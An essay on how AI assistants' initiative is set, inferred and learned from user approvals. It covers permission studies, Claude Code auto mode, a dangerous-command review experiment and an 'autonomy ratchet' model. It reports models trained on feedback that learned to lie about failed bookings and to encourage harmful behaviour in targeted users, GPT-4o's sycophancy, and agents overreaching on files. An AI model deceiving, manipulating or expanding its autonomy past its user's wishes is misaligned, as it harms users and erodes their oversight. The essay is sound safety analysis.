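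One group allowed or denied each action themselves. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and leaving the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

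| Measure | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3 to 26). Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

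The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. If they had approved only 40% of those requests, the same rate as the group that was asked to approve every action, this design would have blocked about 61% of overreach and matched that group.

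It is unclear why participants who wrote rules approved so many requests. The strictest of them had already ruled some actions out, so the people answering the remaining requests were more willing to approve them. This can't explain why a smaller share of overreach was blocked, because that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already set their limits, but Yan's study can't test this.

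The popularity of "ask" is easier to explain. Before the task, participants judged two examples of each kind of action. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. The categories were probably too coarse in those cases. Another 51 "ask" rules came from participants who had wanted the assistant to ask in both examples. Narrower categories might therefore let people decide in advance for up to about half of the "ask" rules, but many people want to decide each time.

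Some users also welcome overreach. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, so blocking less overreach could mean that people got more help they wanted. However, participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 requests that matched examples to which they had earlier answered "never". Overall, the rules matched people's earlier preferences no better than automated review did. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't have revealed the difference.

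The study also had no real stakes, and its three designs differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of writing rules. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original randomised sample, the gaps were larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 people had written rules. The difference from automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

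Rules can also save more time than one short day shows. Participants spent about 31 seconds writing the rules and 98 seconds answering requests. If every day were the same, the rules would save about 45 seconds a day from the second day on, compared with approving everything.

### Writers who configured their own partners

People can also write much more specific settings. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study from Google DeepMind and Cornell University, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor with AI "partners" that offered help unasked. For each partner, participants described a role, chose which events could trigger it (a pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection) and explained in plain language when its help would be relevant. One participant made a partner that brought up Indian market scenarios whenever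 the text discussed India.

The writers created 54 partners and used them in 66 writing sessions over a week. They turned on all three triggers for 31 of them and relied on the written descriptions to narrow down when those partners would act. A language model read the draft and recent keystrokes to decide whether a description applied. These settings therefore still depended on inference, because a pause could mean that the writer was stuck or concentrating.

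Even with personal settings, the writers ignored 58% of the 1,100 interventions, including 64% of those that followed pauses and 35% of those that followed text selections. Yet they rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. An unopened suggestion was easy to ignore because it appeared only as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. A system that treated every ignored tag as a rejection would have made the partners less active even though people liked them.

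Satisfaction also rose by about a third of a point per session, although the partners didn't learn from the writers' reactions. The writers may have improved their settings or got used to the tool. Some of the improvement in Coco's trial could have had similar causes.

Zhang and colleagues designed the study to explore ideas, not to measure effects. It had no comparison group, and all 16 participants already used AI for writing at least weekly. The researchers required everyone to create two partners during training, so the study doesn't show how many people would create any on their own.

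### Choosing a level or having it inferred

Users can read a setting, reverse it, and point to it when the assistant violates it. A setting also records a choice the user actually made. If someone sets "ask before emailing clients", the assistant doesn't have to infer that preference from their responses to dozens of suggestions.

But users have to choose a setting before the relevant case comes up. In Yan's study, every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without hindering the task. Only ten of 35 participants chose that rule, since they couldn't know what situations would come up. "Never" rules elsewhere blocked 11 necessary actions. A setting can also outlast the reason for it if the user never returns to the settings page. The writers did adapt their settings, using 35 of the 54 partners in only one session, but they were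 in a study about configuring partners. More precise settings can also be harder to choose. For example, few people would know whether to set one of Maes and Kozierok's confidence thresholds at 0.8 or 0.9.

Inferring the level takes no effort from the user, and the system can draw finer distinctions than anyone would write down, such as between emails on a busy Monday and a quiet Friday. But the user can't see the estimate, so they may not object until the assistant has done something they dislike. Even then, they can't tell which of their past actions led to it.

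A system that infers preferences can also mistake habits for them. Ruth may approve calendar changes every Monday because she is rushing to a meeting, not because she wants the assistant to make them without asking. PrefMiner's users, for example, accepted only a little over half of the notification rules the app had drawn from their behaviour.

### Mixed designs

PrefMiner's users could reject those rules because the app proposed each one before applying it. Similarly, Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the assistant could propose an "allow" rule for that person and keep asking about new recipients. Suppose eight of the ten emails Omar's assistant asks to send each week go to the same four colleagues. Four confirmed rules would reduce the requests from ten a week to two. Zhang and colleagues propose using records of ignored or rarely activated partners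 to suggest changes to those partners' settings. Neither study tested its proposal.

Users also have to approve each proposed rule, and careless approval does more damage for a rule than for a single email. So the assistant should propose rules rarely and show examples of what each would have allowed, including the most doubtful one.

The assistant can also learn the user's preferences and show them in words, as Coco can. But few people will check a long list of rules, and a rule in a prompt is still only an instruction, which the assistant may not follow. Deletions also have to last. If Ruth deletes "Ruth likes drafts" and the assistant infers it again from the same records a week later, she hasn't corrected it. The assistant should keep her deletion as evidence that outweighs those records.

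A user could also set ceilings on the assistant's initiative and let it learn the right level below them, as Hedwig's hard constraints partly allow for code. Ruth wouldn't have to specify everything else, but she might set the ceilings very low. In Yan's study, 16 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask" for all four categories. With ceilings like these, the assistant could learn when to stay silent or how to phrase a question, but users would still have to approve every action in those categories. Their protection would also depend on reading each request carefully.

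None of these studies compares the same assistant with chosen, inferred and mixed levels, so choosing the best combination is a matter of judgement. Letting the assistant propose narrow changes below a ceiling seems most promising, because it can find a pattern in the user's behaviour and then ask whether that pattern reflects a preference. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Omar could let the assistant move a private appointment after such a countdown and keep "ask" for anything that involves a client.

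## Evidence that users approve without looking

An "ask" rule protects Omar's clients only if he reads what the assistant asks him. The best evidence on whether people read such requests comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. These agents can ask for permission dozens of times in one session, and the companies that make them can record how users respond.

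### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file, unless the user switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

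Anthropic found that interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user stops it.

These figures could mean that people become less careful as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. But even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

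The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that people are watching more closely. Users who approve each step can correct Claude by refusing a request, but with automatic approval they have to interrupt it, so interruptions can rise while attention stays the same. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would require users to interrupt 1% of turns when Claude asks for approval and 21% when it doesn't, assuming both kinds of session have equally many turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. These experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

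The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or corrections. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. While 65% stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users who watch an agent can notice that it is solving the wrong problem, but they are unlikely to stop a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

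The survey also gives some evidence that experienced users don't replace approval with other checks. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received, with significant correlations in 48 of 77 comparisons. In another 110 comparisons, the researchers found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. Although 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, only 20% logged or audited its actions.

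These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones. Still, both explanations are probably partly right. Experienced users seem to watch the overall direction of the work while paying less attention to individual actions.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful user would approve those too.

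However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, and a plan can be harmless but still wrong for the task.

The 97% also leaves out everyone who has turned the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control the computer) or used a mode that bypasses permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. About half of active users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that runs a Python program. That is almost as broad as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

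### The dangerous-command experiment

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve the command.

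Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The table combines the two results, using Anthropic's published figures.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
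| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People added almost nothing to the automated classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed. The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, but Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the command that late, or whether it chose at random when the command would appear. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the later group would contain more of them, and catch rates would fall even if nobody got tired.

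People may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had little to lose because they were working in a special environment, not on their own code. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The rate also depends on the task. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved each action blocked 60% of overreach, with only 18 requests to judge.

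Anthropic published the experiment to justify a new default setting, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming actions, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its protection against malicious instructions.

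Anthropic's evidence from real use has a different weakness. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

### The change of default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic still recommends that people manually check high-stakes changes to live systems.

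This makes later usage data harder to interpret. In the February study, some users may have had manual approval only because it was the default. From August, others will have auto mode for the same reason, so a rise in actions taken without approval won't be evidence that people want more initiative. Auto mode also doesn't learn how much initiative each person wants.

The new default also changes the feedback an assistant could learn from. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude returns to manual approval. Users will therefore see fewer requests, and a larger share of them will involve questionable actions. Users may read these requests more carefully, which would make each answer more informative, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

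### Why people approve

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered this part of the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

The 18 interviews suggest several reasons:

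- **Familiarity.** One person worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.
- **Volume.** The same person said it was impossible to go through them all.
- **Speed.** Another felt that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.
- **Deadlines.** Someone with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they wouldn't read anything.
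- **Other protection.** Some paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

In the last case, approving without reading can be sensible, but applying approvals from a sandbox to the same command on a live system would be a mistake. Approvals given for the other reasons are even weaker evidence of what the person wants the agent to do in future, which is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

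In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. An approval to delete a file may therefore be better evidence of what the user wants than an approval to read one. However, 64% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

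Reviewing code carefully didn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

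Even someone who reads every request can miss a danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request hadn't told users enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Since people mostly report things that go wrong, these numbers can't show how often approvals cause harm.

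Attackers could also exploit this weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. If an assistant learned from the resulting approvals, the attacker would influence what it learned.

### What one approval is worth

The experiment makes it possible to estimate how much an assistant should learn from one approval. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

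odds after approval = odds before × P(approve if wanted) / P(approve if unwanted).

The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, which can stand in for commands users don't want. The experiment doesn't show how often people approve commands they do want, but if the rate is 98%, one approval multiplies the odds that the user wanted the command by 0.98 / 0.864, or about 1.13 (odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%). One rejection multiplies the odds that the user didn't want it by 0.136 / 0.02, or 6.8.

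Suppose Omar's assistant is 90% sure that he wants it to delete a folder. Its confidence should rise to 91% if he approves and fall to 57% if he refuses. One refusal is about as informative as 15 approvals, so an assistant that gives them equal weight will overestimate how much initiative Omar wants.

The next table shows how the value of an approval depends on how attentive the user is. The careful reader is hypothetical, and every row still assumes that people approve 98% of the commands they want.

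| Person approving | Share of unwanted commands approved | Effect of one approval on odds of "wanted" | Effect of one rejection on odds of "unwanted" | Approvals needed to double the odds of "wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 10% | × 9.8 | × 45 | 1 |
| Tester early in a session | 83% | × 1.18 | × 8.5 | 5 |
| Average tester | 86.4% | × 1.13 | × 6.8 | 6 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 95% | × 1.03 | × 2.5 | 23 |

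Changing the 98% affects the result for rejections far more than for approvals. Even if people approved every command they wanted, an average tester's approval would multiply the odds by only 1.16. But at 97%, the overall approval rate in Anthropic's data, a rejection would multiply the odds by 4.5 instead of 6.8, and at 99% it would multiply them by 13.6.

The calculation also assumes that approvals are independent, in which case ten approvals from an average tester would multiply the odds by 3.5. But someone who is clicking through prompts will probably approve all ten for the same reason. In the extreme case, the last nine add no evidence, and all ten together multiply the odds by only 1.13.

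Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. An assistant could therefore give more weight to an approval if the user opened the details first.

Approvals of plans may also be more informative than approvals of commands. Suppose users approve 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. If about half of the plans were good, users would reject about 40% of them, close to the 39% that Anthropic observed. Each approval would then triple the odds that the user wanted the plan, about as much as nine command approvals would. The two approval rates are invented, so this shows only what is possible.

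All of this concerns whether the user wanted a particular command, not whether they want the assistant to stop asking. People seem to differ in how much autonomy they like to give. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in reported autonomy, compared with 2% for differences between kinds of work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% of practitioners refuse blanket permission and prefer a request each time, so a user could approve nearly every request and still want to be asked.

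## How learning from approval can raise initiative nobody chose

An assistant that treats approvals as permission to stop asking could end up with more initiative than its user wanted. In an autonomy ratchet, approvals raise an assistant's initiative level more easily than anything lowers it. For example, if Omar approves several calendar changes and the assistant stops asking about them, he no longer gets requests he could refuse.

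### Three explanations for the same approvals

Suppose Omar approved 85% of his assistant's requests in January and 97% in June. At least three things could explain the rise.

| Explanation | What changed | What happens when a bad request arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | The assistant makes better proposals, and Omar has seen this for himself | He refuses it |
| Fading attention | Omar reads less of each request | He approves it without noticing |
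| Changed preferences | Omar now wants or tolerates things he would have refused in January | He notices, and no longer thinks it is bad |

More initiative makes sense in the first case but not in the second. The third is harder to judge because the assistant may have caused the change.

Trust can also lead to inattention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% of practitioners said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times. That is reasonable, but it makes their later approvals weaker evidence that the agent is still reliable.

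### Twenty approvals in a row

Suppose Omar's assistant stops asking about a type of action once he has approved it 20 times in a row. If he doesn't want this type of action and rejects each request with probability r, the chance that he approves the first 20 is

(1 − r)²⁰.

Values for r can come from Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment, where the testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The last row of the table again assumes that people approve 98% of the actions they want.

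| Type of request | Chance of approving the first 20 | Average number of requests before the assistant stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, and Omar rejects 17% | 0.02 | 238 |
| Unwanted, and Omar rejects 5% | 0.36 | 36 |
| Wanted, and Omar approves 98% | 0.67 | 25 |

The numbers in the last column are higher than 20 because every refusal resets the count. But a refusal does nothing else, so the assistant will eventually stop asking in all three cases. If Omar is tired, the assistant takes only slightly longer to stop asking about actions he doesn't want than about actions he does.

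The borrowed rates may not fit Omar, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, while he would see the same unwanted request repeatedly. He might get used to it, or get annoyed and start refusing.

The calculation also assumes that his answers are independent. Suppose half his days are good and half are bad, and he rejects 29% of unwanted requests on good days and 5% on bad ones. He still rejects 17% on average, but if all 20 requests arrive on the same day, the chance that he approves them all is 18% instead of 2%.

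### After the assistant stops asking

From then on, Omar can object only if he notices an unwanted action afterwards. If he notices one in 50, and a single complaint makes the assistant start asking again, it will carry out 50 unwanted actions on average before he complains. If he rejects 5% of requests, it will then need to make about 36 more requests before it stops asking again. In the long run, it will act without asking about 58% of the time. Even a seemingly cautious rule, which requires 20 approvals to raise the level and only one complaint to lower it, produces a ratchet if Omar rarely notices unwanted actions.

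The effects can spread to other types of action. If the assistant used to ask Omar 40 times a day and now asks 15, it gets fewer corrections and he gets less practice at spotting wrong invoices. Feng and colleagues recommend lower levels of autonomy where users want to build skills. If Omar's judgement gets worse, he will approve more of the remaining bad requests, and the assistant will stop asking about those too.

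However, he might read each request more carefully if there were fewer of them. If his rejection rate rose from 5% to 17%, the assistant would need 238 requests instead of 36 to stop asking about another unwanted type of action. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

### Preferences that a system can change

The model above assumes that Omar never comes to want the action. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its mathematical model, a person's state of mind determines how they rate an AI system's actions, and those actions can change the person's state of mind. The system's designers therefore have to choose which state of mind to base the ratings on.

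In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third theory onwards, so the best strategy is to convert him. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind. A system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change a person's state of mind if the best average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent this, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, are rewarded immediately.

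Something similar could happen with initiative. Suppose Ruth hates it when her assistant writes to clients for her, but would stop minding after a month. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and all eight have problems. The table applies five of them to Ruth.

| Whose preferences count | What the assistant should do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at the start | Never write to clients | It would ignore a genuine change of mind, for instance if her workload doubled |
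| Ruth's at each moment | Annoy her for a month, then collect approvals | The assistant gains by changing her |
| Ruth's at the end | The same, without even counting the bad month | It has still more freedom to change her |
| Ruth's on reflection | Whatever she would conclude after careful thought | Somebody has to decide what that is |
| All versions of Ruth | Only things that leave no version worse off than having no assistant | This may rule out nearly all help |

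Fixing the preferences in advance doesn't prevent influence either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into a life he no longer wanted. The same can happen with preferences chosen on reflection.

These examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's designers already know how people's preferences will change. They also point out that people generally help one another acceptably without such a theory. Not every change is harmful, since users often come to want more proactive help as they get used to it. But if the assistant itself made Ruth stop minding, her later approval doesn't show that the assistant was right to start.

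### Models trained on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played its users and gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on these ratings.

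In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. The training therefore rewarded false reports, which is a problem for an assistant that acts first and reports afterwards because its users rely on those reports to be honest.

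In another setting, the model gave therapy-style advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use, it learned to recognise those users from their background and gave harmful encouragement mainly to them. The other 98% got appropriate advice, so average results would have hidden the problem. The trained models also often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

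Adding safety examples did little to fix this, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the first model stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making them.

These experiments show what such training can do, but they don't measure how often it happens. The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour by design, although Williams and colleagues think at least some real users would give similar ratings. They expect the problem to be worse in models tuned to one person, but they didn't test this. Later evidence from real products shows milder effects. In 2026, Cursor's Composer learned from a flawed reward to ask too many questions, so it took less initiative.

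### The GPT-4o update

A few months after these experiments, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its initial explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

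Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and people in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

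This case shows that approval can mislead a company even when it measures approval carefully. It is weaker evidence about initiative, because the update affected how ChatGPT talked, not what it did without asking. OpenAI was also changing one model for everybody, so the problem showed up in feedback from many people within days. If Omar's own assistant gradually takes on too much, he may be the only person who could notice.

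### How much of this researchers have observed

Some evidence supports each part of the ratchet. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and Hedwig asks less often about a file after repeated approvals. One of the Electric Elves assistants learned from its user's answers to act too independently, although those answers weren't careless.

In the other direction, Anthropic reports that the share of command-line users with a rule letting some shell commands run without asking for approval was growing by about one percentage point a week in mid-2026. But users write these rules themselves, and Anthropic doesn't say how often they delete them or whether they regret them.

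No published trial appears to have tracked an assistant that takes more initiative with each user after approvals and compared the new level with what the user wanted, though companies may have such data. For now, the idea that learning from a user's approvals keeps pushing initiative up is mostly an inference from evidence about the separate steps. Initiative also doesn't have to rise, because an assistant that gets feedback only when it intervenes can become too quiet instead.

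### Weighting approvals by attention

A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval, so an assistant that weighted the two correctly would avoid the ratchet in the model above. If Omar rejects 17% of requests for actions he doesn't want and approves 98% of requests for actions he does, the assistant's estimate of the odds that he wants the unwanted action would halve about every three requests. If he rejects only 5%, the odds would halve about every 43 requests, so even from his tired answers, the assistant would eventually learn to hold back.

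But the assistant has to know how tired the user is. If it assumes that he rejects 17% of unwanted requests when he really rejects 5%, its estimate of the odds that he wants the action doubles about every 14 requests, and its initiative ratchets up again. The assistant could estimate his attention from how long he looks at a request. This would mean monitoring him more closely, and it could still misjudge him, because a quick answer to a familiar request may be a careful one.

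### Permissions that expire

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends limiting permissions in high-stakes areas to the duration of the task, checking them continuously, and revoking them automatically. When a permission expires, the assistant goes back to asking, even if Omar has noticed nothing wrong.

If permissions expire, the assistant has to ask the user more often, and he may approve those requests by habit too. Suppose an unwanted permission comes up for renewal every month. It will last 20 months on average if he refuses 5% of such renewals, and about six months if he refuses 17%. Expiry works better if permissions lapse when he doesn't answer or hasn't needed them, though he may then wonder why the assistant has stopped doing something useful.

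### Review questions and planted mistakes

The assistant could occasionally ask about a whole pattern of behaviour: "I moved 14 meetings without asking this month. Should I keep doing that?" It should list the meetings, most doubtful first, because Omar can't judge much from the total alone.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a company's design for agents that earn autonomy one skill at a time, recommends periodically testing whether reviewers are still paying attention. A test could be a request with a deliberate mistake that has no effect if the user approves it. Even a few tests would be informative, because someone who catches 90% of mistakes has a 0.1% chance of missing three in a row, compared with about 64% for an average tester in Anthropic's experiment. But planted mistakes waste time and could make Omar distrust real requests, so he should agree to them in advance.

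### Checking outcomes

Another option is to look at what happened after the assistant acted. Suppose it takes 200 unrequested actions a month, and Omar reviews ten chosen at random. If 5% of the actions were unwanted, there is about a 40% chance that he will see at least one of them. He doesn't have to catch problems in advance, but any harm has already happened by the time he reviews the action. An action can also turn out well even though he wanted to do it himself.

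The evidence for giving an assistant more authority should come from outside the assistant. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that an agent often produces the test results and task histories that would justify the increase. In the booking experiment, for example, users' ratings rewarded false reports that the airline's records would have exposed.

### Asking for consent to each increase

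Under Weber and Taneja's design, an agent needs a person's recorded authorisation to move up a level, but the system moves it down automatically if its work gets worse. To qualify for promotion, the agent's correction rate must be lower than it was three review periods earlier and below a set limit. If a reliable quality score is available, it must also be high enough.

An agent can meet both correction requirements because its reviewer is tired. Suppose 10% of its drafts are faulty throughout. If the reviewer catches 17% of the faults at first and 5% later, the correction rate falls from 1.7% to 0.5%, and the agent seems to have improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem, so they want to monitor reviewers' attention. They haven't reported data from real use, and their small test measured the quality of written answers, not whether promotions were justified.

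Asking for consent should help, because Omar may think more about one question on a lasting change than about the twentieth routine request. If he refused unwanted increases as often as Claude Code users reject plans (39%), adding the consent question after the first 20 requests would lower the chance that an unwanted type of action gets through from 36% to 22%. The assistant must not use how often he says yes to learn how to word these questions, or it could learn to make them more persuasive.

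Zhang and Zhang add a fixed ceiling. Below it, the system can reduce an agent's authority at any time but needs evidence to increase it, and only the user can raise the ceiling. They would also suspend a permission if the agent changed in ways the user hadn't allowed for, or if the task moved to a new stage, such as from drafting an email to sending it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise lets authority recover only within a limit the user has declared. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if an external program correctly checks every action, but the ratchet can still operate below that ceiling.

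Changed preferences are the hardest to guard against, because Ruth could read a consent question carefully and still give an answer that the assistant has shaped. The assistant could remind her what she said at the start: "In January, you wanted to write to clients yourself. Do you still?" It could also go back, for a week, to asking before it acts and see whether she chooses the higher level again. She would have to answer extra questions that week, and she would still have to decide which of her two preferences to follow.
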